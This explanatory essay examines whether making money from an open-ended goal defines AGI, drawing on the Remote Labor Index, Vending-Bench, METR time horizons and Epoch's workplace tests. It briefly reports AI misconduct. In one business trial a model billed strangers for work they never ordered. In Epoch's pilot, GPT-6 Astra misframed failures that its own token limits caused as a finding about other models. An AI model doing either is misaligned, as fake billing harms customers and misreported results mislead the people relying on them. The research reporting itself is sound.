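| Definition | Adviser | Trading program | Contractor | Founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Fails, since most jobs require more than answers | Fails, since it does one job | Passes, unless the list includes jobs such as founder or investor | Passes |
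| OpenAI's charter | Fails, since it isn't autonomous | Fails, since it does one kind of work | Probably passes, depending on what "highly autonomous" means | Passes |
| Levels of AGI | General, if its answers cover enough tasks | Narrow, perhaps Superhuman | General, at a high level | General, at a high level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Potentially high | Close to zero | Potentially 100 percent | Potentially 100 percent |
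| Universal intelligence | Depends on how often answers earn rewards | Very low | Probably high | Probably high |
| Open-goal definition | Fails | Passes on results alone | Fails | Passes |

The definitions differ most in how they classify the adviser. Legg and Hutter concluded that if an agent never used its intelligence, that intelligence would be "unobservable" and of no practical consequence. The adviser differs somewhat from such an agent because their framework counts an answer as an action. It could score well wherever good answers earn rewards, but it would score poorly wherever success requires placing an order or moving a chess piece.

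If the potter followed the adviser's instructions exactly, the two might make a lot of money together. Under the open-goal definition, the adviser would still not count as having done this alone, and how much that matters depends on how much judgment the potter had to contribute. The trading program does meet the definition, although it is as narrow as Deep Blue, so it looks like a false positive.

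The contractor is hard to imagine because some jobs require the ability it is supposed to lack. Founders, investors and chief executives are paid largely to decide what is worth doing, and a contractor that could do any job could do theirs. A task-range definition that covered every job would therefore include the open-goal definition. But actual task-range definitions tend to require only "most" work or "most" tasks, so a system can satisfy them without this ability.

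OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) write in *Built for broad benefit* that "deciding what is worth doing" will be a key long-term role for people, even though the company plans to give everyone a personal AGI. This could mean choosing only the ends, or also choosing how to pursue them. A potter who tells an agent to make money has already decided that money is worth having, but leaves the agent to decide whether to sell teapots or software. If people only need to choose the ends, OpenAI's plan is compatible with an AGI like the founder. If they also need to choose the business, the personal AGI would be closer to the contractor.

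The founder can meet all the definitions, but some require abilities that running a business doesn't. A founder that couldn't process sound could run an online shop using only text, but it would lose up to 10 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and so fall short of AGI.

### Whether generality requires autonomy

Several researchers have argued that AI could become general while remaining a tool. Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky described such software as first calculating which action would best achieve some result, then either displaying the answer or carrying out the action. Since programmers can separate these two steps, he argued that people should expect AGI to be a "tool-AGI" that, like Google Maps,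 only displays its conclusions.

K. Eric Drexler has proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services. Each would do a limited task, and some would develop new services on demand. Together, they could do an enormous range of work without any single system pursuing a broad goal of its own. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, without having or pursuing goals.

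These proposals make a good case that a system can have knowledge without agency, but making money involves many decisions in sequence. A tool could rank fifty business ideas for the potter, who would then pick one, try it and report the results. Even if the tool had all the founder's knowledge, the potter would have to do the software loop's job, returning for more advice after every rejected photograph or slow week.

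The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not put up with this for long. Branwen notes that if a person's review takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the number of decisions. Branwen also points to "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

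Branwen thinks that customers want results more than advice. Investors don't want excellent stock tips, he writes: "we want a money pump spitting cash at us". This is very close to the open-goal definition, but it is a claim about demand. It gives companies a strong reason to build agents, but it doesn't show that a tool can't be AGI. The chess example is also limited, because players could tell from clear wins and losses when computers had become stronger, whereas it can take years to find out whether a business decision was wise.

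Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. To find out what customers will pay, the potter's agent can list the same teapot at two prices and compare the sales. An adviser without tools can only use information that other people have already gathered. Branwen adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only communicating, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when other actions don't help.

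That last point also supports the opposite side. If the founder's owner removed its bank account and web access and allowed it only to answer questions, the founder would keep all its knowledge, and it would be strange to say it was no longer general. But it could no longer make money, so it would fail the open-goal definition. Generality therefore doesn't require this kind of autonomy, even if autonomy turns out to be the best way to develop it.

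In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre avoids the problem by making autonomy a separate part of the definition. He interprets AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. Existing systems might be capable but narrow, general but in constant need of oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. By this standard the adviser lacks autonomy and the trading program lacks generality, so neither is AGI.

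Aguirre wants the definition to identify what people should not build. He argues that the three properties together would let machines replace people wholesale, and he recommends building powerful "Tool AI" that does not combine high levels of all three. This makes sense only if a system can be highly general without being highly autonomous. So Aguirre's definition of AGI requires autonomy, but his view of generality is compatible with Karnofsky's.

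### Paid work that someone else has specified

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents do real freelance projects. It contains 240 projects in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed to complete it and the work a human professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

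An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three trained evaluators compare it with the professional's work and judge, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The agent's automation rate is the percentage of projects it completes to this standard.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 percent. Its successful projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2 percent, so it tended to succeed at the cheaper ones. These amounts are what human professionals had charged for the same work, not money the agent earned. Evaluators found that nearly 46 percent of the agents' submissions were of poor quality and about 36 percent were incomplete. One typical failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes included sound effects, logos, reports and interactive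 charts.

GPT-5 scored 1.7 percent, although it scored 57 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Both measure performance across a range of tasks, but a complete project needs many abilities to work together. If a project had ten essential steps and an agent had a 70 percent chance of getting each right, independently of the others, it would complete the project less than 3 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also found that agents often couldn't check their work and correct their mistakes, especially when this required looking at a building design or playing a game.

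Progress has been fast since late 2025, when agents could do almost none of these projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model, released in November 2026, scored 41.3 percent. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent.

This is strong evidence of progress toward the contractor, but weaker evidence of progress toward the founder. The index starts after someone has decided that freelancing is a good way to earn money, found a client, won the job and agreed on a price. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, as well as work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. An agent running its own business would face all of these.

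An agent that scores 41.3 percent could make a living if it could tell in advance which projects it would do well. It could accept those and turn down the rest, as human freelancers do. Without that judgment, it would disappoint almost three clients in five, and bad reviews would soon leave it without work. The index doesn't measure this judgment, because every agent receives the same projects and can't decline any.

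## Whether making money shows general intelligence

Making money from scratch requires an agent to judge which work is worth doing, which is part of its appeal as a test of general intelligence. Laid out in full, the argument for the test has four steps:

1. Making money from an unspecified start requires many different skills.
2. Competition removes the easy ways to make money, so one fixed trick won't keep working.
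3. Customers decide whether a business makes a profit, which makes profit hard to fake.
4. A system that reliably makes money is therefore generally intelligent.

This is a reasonable description of most people who build a successful business. But AI systems can make money in ways that few people can.

### Many skills or one

In 2023 Suleyman thought that AI still lacked several things it needed to run his online shop, including a way to combine many goals and subgoals into one process, a reliable memory, and up-to-date information about components and shipping. Fortune (2023) described his test as a measure of the ability to set goals, plan and carry out complex tasks. Running a business also exposes weaknesses that an average score would hide. If the potter's agent writes beautiful listings but overlooks a clause that makes the shop pay for breakages, the shop could lose money on every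 teapot.

But an agent can make money without opening a shop. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023) points out that people don't usually treat automated trading as a measure of intelligence, or at least not of the system's intelligence as opposed to its designer's. The engineering site Hackaday suggested an even simpler method, a spreadsheet script that analyzes the performance of mutual funds and waits long enough for its investment to grow.

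Suleyman's 2023 wording rules out both methods, but his 2026 rewording allows them. The open-goal definition therefore involves a trade-off. Giving a system more freedom to choose its business tests its judgment better, but also makes it more likely to choose a business that takes only one skill.

Success in a ready-made business is limited evidence of general intelligence, because someone else chose the business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. After AI had run a real vending machine in Anthropic's office for a year, Andon Labs cofounder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better". Yet when Andon Labs let models choose their own businesses, all 15 businesses lost money, and the top-ranked model sold nothing. The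 comparison is rough, since that trial lasted only 77 hours, but it suggests that running a business and choosing one are separate abilities.

An AI can have advantages in making money that require no business skill. It can buy a mispriced item before any person has read the listing. Its owner can open a thousand shops, each run by a copy of the AI, and keep the two that succeed. Novelty also attracts customers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the first two weeks of a Stockholm café run by an AI agent, where some customers presumably came because of the AI.

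Speed and copying are real features of an AI system, so it seems fair to count them toward what it can earn, but they don't make its abilities broader. The publicity an AI-run café attracts would fade if such cafés became common. An evaluator who wants to measure breadth could require a different line of business in each attempt.

### How well competition works

Suppose the potter's agent notices that teapots shaped like cats sell for twice the usual price. Other potters will soon make cat teapots too, and the price will fall. To keep making money, the agent has to keep finding new ideas. One reader of the Hackaday article reasoned similarly about Suleyman's test, betting that if there were an easy, certain way to multiply money by ten, someone involved would steal it.

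This is the best reason to connect profit with general intelligence. It rewards something close to what Byrnes means by AGI. A reader of *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks*, a July 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, summarized Byrnes's meaning as the ability to figure out things one doesn't know how to do. Byrnes contrasts this with already knowing how to do lots of things.

However, competitors can't always copy a good idea. A patent, an exclusive contract or a famous name can protect an unchanging business for years, and a trading firm can keep its method secret. Programmers can also update a narrow system whenever its method stops working. The business then adapts because of the programmers' intelligence, not the system's, so a fair test would have to forbid such updates.

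Competitors also take time to respond, so Huang's imaginary app, which earns a fortune but not "forever", could pass a short test before anybody copied it. Seth, a commenter on Language Log, raised a similar problem with fashion and gag gifts, where almost everything fails but a seller who catches a trend can make a huge amount. Seth asked how many failed products the AI would be allowed before and after its hit.

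Measuring the balance again a year later would help, though a product that stops selling isn't always a sign of poor judgment. A sensible founder might sell pumpkin-shaped teapots in October and stop in November. It matters more whether the agent then finds something else to sell.

Competition also makes failure harder to interpret. A system that passed the test one year could fail it a few years later, without having become any worse, because many equally good agents had entered its markets. Under a definition based on profit, it would no longer be AGI.

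### What a bank balance can hide

Profit is harder to fake than a test score, as long as the money comes from willing customers. A model that takes a written exam may have seen the answers during training, and a confident tone can win over a human judge. Neither helps much when a customer has to pay for a product, and a model can't have seen next month's demand during training.

Making money may not show general intelligence. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which one model billed strangers for work they had never ordered. If enough of them had paid, the model would have looked successful. Another model paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs did not count as revenue. The accounts also have to include the cost of running the models, which was around $2,800 for the seven agents. They spent about $360 on real transactions, so their bank balances showed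 only a small part of the loss.

An elaborate fraud may take real intelligence, because the swindler has to work out what the victim believes, but spam takes much less. If one recipient in 10,000 paid a fake bill for $49, a million messages would bring in $4,900. The word "legally" in Suleyman's 2026 version would exclude the fake bills, but a business can annoy or mislead many people without breaking the law.

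Andon Labs set stricter rules for *Make Me a Million-Bench*. According to Faisal, the rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. The refund rule is especially useful because customers the agent has deceived can take back their money, which lowers its score. But the rules also exclude some honest businesses, such as a potter who makes teapots to order and can't deliver them in a day. An evaluator would also need to confirm that the customers had no connection to the agent or its owner, and wait until the refund period had ended before counting the money.

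### How much luck can do

Suppose an agent has no skill and makes only fair bets, meaning bets that on average leave it with the same amount of money. It starts with $100,000, can't borrow, and stops when it has either $1 million or nothing. Let *p* be the chance that it reaches $1 million. Its average final balance over many attempts is then *p* times $1 million, because the other attempts end with nothing. Fair bets can't raise that average above the original $100,000, so:

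$$p \times 1{,}000{,}000 \le 100{,}000, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad p \le 0.1$$

In a fair game, the agent has at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching ten times its stake, whatever its betting strategy and however long it plays. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) gives in general form: the chance that a player's money ever reaches 1/α times the stake is at most α.

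An unskilled agent can get the full 10 percent. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) adds the converse of the rule, that for any event with a probability of α or less, some bet multiplies the money at risk by at least 1/α if the event happens. The agent could stake everything on a one-in-ten event that pays ten times the stake. Or it could try to double its money three times in a row, which works one time in eight and produces $800,000. Staking all of that on an 80 percent chance of $1 million makes the overall chance one-eighth of 80 percent, or 10 percent.

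Real opportunities are rarely exactly fair. Fees and wasted stock would usually push an unskilled shopkeeper's chances well below 10 percent. Investments tend to grow, which raises the chances. If the agent's money grew by an average of 7 percent a year, its maximum chance would be about 10.3 percent after six months and almost 20 percent after ten years.

The size of the target matters even more. An agent making fair bets can have up to a 500/520 chance, or about 96 percent, of turning $500 into $520, so a potter whose agent has made $20 has learned almost nothing about its skill.

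### How many passes are enough

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how convincing a pass would be. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks an agent has a 5 percent chance of being skilled. Suppose also that a skilled agent passes Suleyman's test 50 percent of the time, and an unskilled one 10 percent of the time.

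Out of 1,000 such agents, 50 would be skilled, and 25 of those would pass. Of the 950 unskilled agents, 95 would pass. So 25 of the 120 agents that passed, or about 21 percent, would be skilled. Each further pass multiplies the odds that an agent is skilled by five, because a skilled agent is five times as likely to pass as an unskilled one.

| Result | Odds that the agent is skilled | Probability that it is skilled |
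|---|---|---|
| No attempts yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One pass | 5 to 19 | 21% |
| Two passes out of two | 25 to 19 | 57% |
| Three passes out of three | 125 to 19 | 87% |

These results depend on the assumptions. A skeptic who started at 1 percent would reach only about 56 percent after three passes. The original evaluator would be at 42 percent after two passes and one failure.

Requiring three passes in a row would be too strict, because a skilled agent would manage this only one time in eight. Ten attempts would be more informative. Five passes out of ten would raise the probability to about 90 percent, and a skilled agent would pass at least five times in about 62 percent of cases. The ten stakes would total $1 million.

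The evaluator would also have to set the number of attempts in advance and report every result. If a company tested 20 unskilled agents, each with a 10 percent chance of passing, there would be about an 88 percent chance that at least one passed, and the company could publicize only that result. The attempts should be as independent as possible, since five shops that sell the same Christmas decoration are likely to succeed or fail together.

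Results can vary widely even for one model. In the Andon Labs trial, the five businesses that Claude Fable 5.2 started lost between $95 and $503.

### From reliable profit to general intelligence

Repeating the test can rule out luck, but it can't rule out that the system is skilled at only one narrow task. The imaginary trading program would pass ten times out of ten, and the calculation would correctly show that it was skilled, but only at trading.

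Philosophers have a similar dispute about how much behavior reveals about intelligence. In a 2026 commentary in Nature, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that current AI systems already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that people judge one another's intelligence by behavior, and that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates".

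The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments that good outputs alone can't establish intelligence. In principle, an enormous look-up table that listed a suitable reply to every possible message could pass Turing's test without being intelligent. Nobody could build such a table for running a business, but Maudlin also made the more practical point that what people know about how something works should affect what they infer from its behavior.

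Human abilities tend to go together. Someone who has built a successful pottery business can almost certainly also follow a recipe, plan a trip and explain a bill to a customer. AI abilities are more uneven. One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that GPT models could analyze differential equations better than most people with a mathematics degree, but couldn't cite a reference correctly. The post's author replied that such weaknesses were disappearing.

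If AI abilities become more even across fields, profit will be better evidence of general intelligence. Until then, a system that reliably makes money would also need to do well in unrelated fields before anyone could reasonably call it generally intelligent.

### Most people would fail

Hackaday wrote of the million-dollar test, "By that measure, most of us aren't intelligent, either." Language Log adds that many capable people would choose not to take part, or would do badly if they did. People are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes most of them seems wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a much lower level, that of a well-educated adult. Few such adults could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months.

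Lenthall-Cleary raised the same objection to Byrnes, who had said that existing AI was nowhere near able to found a company and increase its revenue to $1 billion a year without human help. Lenthall-Cleary called this an "insane" standard for AGI because "almost all humans wouldn't qualify", and suggested that an AI able to do it on demand might be closer to superintelligence, meaning intelligence well beyond the human level. Byrnes answered that the company was only an example of something AI couldn't yet do, not his definition of AGI. He had chosen an extreme case for people who thought that a model with top scores on very hard exams had little left to learn.

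The LessWrong post extends the criticism to any definition that requires AGI to do everything any human can do. Because that includes whatever Einstein could do, it is a standard for geniuses. The post proposes several lower levels. A "baby AGI" can solve new problems well within the human range, even if it is below average. A "weak AGI" reasons as well as a person but may lack other abilities, such as long-term memory. A "strong AGI" can do everything an average person can do on a computer. The author worries that overly demanding definitions make people underestimate how fast AI is improving.

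One reader took the opposite view, writing that "if your AGI definition includes most humans, it sucks." The reader argued that all the interesting things humanity does depend on abilities most people lack, and that people had spent years reading about the dangers of AGI and would expect the word to refer to something that powerful. The author replied that the book the reader had cited, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, was about superintelligence rather than AGI. Another reader proposed comparing AI with a median person who has had a month of training for the task. That seems fairer, since most people don't know the rules of chess but could learn them.

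The objection from ordinary people rules out using Suleyman's pass mark to define AGI, but it doesn't refute the four-step argument. Winning a marathon is excellent evidence of fitness, but a definition of fitness that required it would exclude almost everyone. Similarly, an AI could demonstrate general intelligence by making a fortune, but an AI that failed to make one might still be generally intelligent.

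Lowering the pass mark would let more people pass, but it would also make passing by luck easier. One solution is to require a longer record. If an agent received $500 at the start of every month and made only fair bets, its chance of reaching $520 every month could be as high as 62 percent over twelve months but would be below 10 percent over sixty. Five years of small profits would therefore be about as hard to achieve by luck as one tenfold gain, and would be closer to what an ordinary self-employed person does.

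### Whether profit is the wrong measure

Gizmodo's article about Suleyman's test objects to equating intelligence with wealth. It argues that an AI might design a product that sells, but the test doesn't measure whether the product is any good or helps anyone. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues more broadly that definitions of AGI often treat choices that are partly about values as purely technical. Using profit to measure intelligence involves such a choice. Someone might get rich selling worthless diet pills, while a programmer might earn nothing from free software that millions of people use.

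Suleyman can fairly reply that he wanted to measure whether an AI could have "a meaningful impact in the world", not whether it was intelligent. Kenny Easwaran defended the test on the same grounds in the comments on Language Log, arguing that anything that could reliably turn $100,000 into $1 million would soon have a great deal of wealth and power. If it could reinvest everything and increase its money tenfold each time, it would have $10 billion after five rounds. Markets would probably prevent this well before then, but even two rounds would produce $10 million. An AI that became rich would affect other people even if it had made its money by selling diet pills.

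This defense works for Suleyman's artificial capable intelligence, but it is less helpful for defining AGI, because a narrow trading program could also gain wealth and power.

Supporters of the open-goal definition could answer that making money is only one example of an open-ended goal. Language Log suggests that people in other fields would prefer tests based on their own work, such as managing a lawsuit, running and publishing a psychology experiment, or overseeing a home renovation. These examples were meant as a criticism, but they could be combined into a better test that requires a system to achieve goals in all these fields. A trading program would fail it. The definition would then depend on a range of goals, much as task-range definitions depend on a range of tasks, and its supporters would have to decide how many goals were enough.

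## What the definition assumes about planning

To follow the instruction "make money", an agent first has to find a smaller goal, such as selling fifty teapots before Christmas, and then work toward it for weeks without losing track. This takes several abilities, which the open-goal definition treats as one, and existing tests cover some of them much better than others.

### Six abilities

Suppose the potter gives an agent $500 and tells it to make money. The agent has to:

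1. choose a subgoal, starting with the line of business
2. split the subgoal into steps, in an order that makes sense, so that it doesn't pay for advertisements before it has any teapots
3. remember for weeks what it has learned, including why it rejected a supplier
4. notice when something has failed, even if no error message appears
5. drop a bad plan after spending money on it
6. judge when it has made enough money to stop

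The potter could remove the first and last items by asking for fifty sales before Christmas. The agent would still need the other four.

An agent needs judgment to decide when to drop a bad plan. If it has spent $300 on molds for cat-shaped teapots and sold two, it can't recover the $300, so it should compare only what the remaining $200 would earn in cat teapots with what it would earn elsewhere. But an agent that gives up after every slow week will never finish anything. It needs to remember earlier slow weeks and have a reasonable estimate of how many sales to expect in one.

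In 2023, Suleyman listed some of this among the things he thought AI still lacked, using the developers' term "hierarchical planning". In a hierarchy, a failure at one level can require a change at a higher one. An agent selling teapots should replace a photograph that the shop site rejects, but if nobody buys the teapots at any price, it should change the product. Suleyman described splitting a goal into steps and coordinating them, but he didn't mention abandoning a goal or deciding when to stop.

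When GPT-3 was still a leading language model, the blogger nostalgebraist's post *autonomy: the missing AGI ingredient?* used "autonomy" for a broader group of abilities that any AGI should have. These include working over months, recalling relevant experience from long ago, revising old beliefs, keeping track of the wider situation and holding stable goals. An AGI may forget things that are unlikely to be useful later. Developers at the time trained a model on a fixed collection of data and then froze it, so the post called its lack of autonomy "more like a category mistake than a flaw". Nobody had trained the models to do these things, and there were hardly any tests for them.

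One reader replied that autonomy would be a "trivial and obvious modification" once an AI was truly intelligent. Chatbots didn't know the date, for example, but a programmer could easily tell them. Telling a chatbot the date supplies missing information, but it won't help an agent decide which of three months of supplier emails still matter.

Programmers tried the easy modification in the spring of 2023. AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed a goal, the model proposed tasks and attempted them, and the software saved the results as searchable notes. Suleyman cited AutoGPT that July as a sign that many of the ingredients were in place. The loop and notes were easy to build, but the plans were often hopeless, and agents wasted money on steps that led nowhere. Today's agents still use a loop and notes, but their models have changed far more,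 partly because developers now train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

### The arithmetic of long jobs

Small error rates matter a great deal when a job has many steps. Suppose a job has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *r*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the job. The chance of success is then:

$$P = r^{n}$$

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time makes five errors on average in a 500-step job, and its chance of making none is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent. If it can catch and repair 95 percent of its errors, only one step in 2,000 leaves an unrepaired error (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005), and its chance of success rises to about 78 percent.

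| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 500 steps | Longest job with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, no repairs | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 99.9%, no repairs | 61% | 693 steps |
| 99%, with 95% of errors repaired | 78% | 1,386 steps |

A fairly careless agent that checks its work therefore does better than one that makes a tenth as many errors and never checks.

The formula is too pessimistic in some ways. Errors tend to cluster, because some jobs suit an agent and others don't. Suppose an agent errs on 0.1 percent of steps in half of its jobs and 1.9 percent in the other half. The average is still 1 percent, but the agent would complete about 30 percent of its 500-step jobs, rather than the 0.7 percent the formula gives. Most errors in business are also survivable. A misspelled listing might cost the potter one sale, and there are many ways to make a profit.

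The formula is too optimistic in other ways. An agent that sends its whole $500 to a swindler may notice the mistake immediately but have no way to repair it. Checking also takes time and money. A repair rate of 95 percent is plausible for rejected photographs, since the shop site reports the problem, but much less plausible for a price that is slightly too high. Most importantly, the formula takes the plan as given, so it doesn't account for the possibility that an agent could complete all 500 steps perfectly and be left with teapots that nobody wants.

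### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses task length to measure AI ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. One way to write the curve is:

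$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon (the value of *t* at which the agent succeeds half the time), and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* were 1, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would complete a third of 80-hour tasks, and its 80 percent horizon would be 10 hours.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A better example of a long task is repairing a complex program in which each fix exposes another fault. That requires an agent to remember what it has tried and to abandon approaches that don't work.

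Errors cluster in METR's data as well. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's first set of tasks had shown a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. At the new rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, which under the simple formula for long jobs would mean eliminating about 90 percent of unrepaired errors each year.

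The exact horizons are much less certain than the direction. An earlier update of the test, released in January (METR, 2026), used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the others. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update includes much longer tasks, but most of their human times are also estimates.

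*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, varied the treatment of human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. Another outside analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), covered 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

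### Why long tasks may not prepare an agent to choose its own

An agent that can do a week of difficult software work has most of what it needs to carry out a plan. But METR's tasks are designed to be self-contained, well specified and checkable by a program. The professionals it hires have as little background knowledge as the agent, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. It warns that most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score, and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks.

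Progress has been uneven, plausibly because reinforcement learning needs some way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Code either passes its tests or doesn't, and a model can make thousands of attempts in a day. A new pottery shop may take a year to succeed or fail, and even then nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out. A reader of nostalgebraist's post had noticed a similar pattern years earlier. This reader thought that the machine learning industry could solve almost any well-defined problem, but that the most difficult problems were hard to turn into test cases.

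In its November update, METR tried to measure judgment more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" in the design exercise, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". That is progress, but METR had too few such tasks to estimate how fast judgment is improving.

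Results from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work with horizons estimated from METR's chart for similar models. In that comparison, the horizon on real work at an 80 percent success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours. Poor judgment may explain only part of this difference, because an employee's request often depends on conversations and habits that the model has never encountered. A talented new colleague would also be handicapped by not knowing them.

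The research group Epoch AI has found more specific weaknesses by testing models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, the units of text a model processes, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

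Unnoticed failure of this kind would be expensive in business. The potter's agent might set up a payment page that rejects every foreign card, see no foreign sales and conclude that foreigners don't like teapots. Every later decision based on that conclusion could be well reasoned and still be wrong.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including newer ones and the two at the top of its own index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes a bad plan harder to drop.

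Relying on first attempts is a serious weakness in an agent that has to choose a business, because its first idea is rarely the best of the fifty it could compare. Reusing ideas matters less, since many people make a living from ordinary cafés and shops, although a familiar idea is likely to face more competitors. Epoch's tasks also come from only one organization, and its standard is demanding. By October it had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try.

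### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs designed *Vending-Bench 2* to test whether a model can keep running a business well over a long period. The model starts with $500 and manages one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, orders products to a storage space and moves them to the machine. Card payments reach its account automatically, but the model has to collect cash. Sales vary with price, season, weather and the day of the week.

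The machine's location costs $2 a day, or $730 over the year, more than the model starts with. A model that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. If it then failed to pay the fee for more than ten consecutive days, its run would end early.

Some suppliers try to cheat by quoting absurd prices or by promising one thing and offering another, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The model needs its tools for notes and reminders because a full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A model that got each step right 99.9 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of completing even 3,000 steps without an error. The successful models must therefore be recovering from mistakes, since none could do well here by avoiding them.

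The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs. Unsold stock counts for nothing, so a sensible model has to stop buying in time to sell what it has. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for three models that it tested in September, alongside earlier ones:

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of starting money |
|---|---|---|
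| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 times |

These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The best models all kept using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and found good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by looking for better suppliers.

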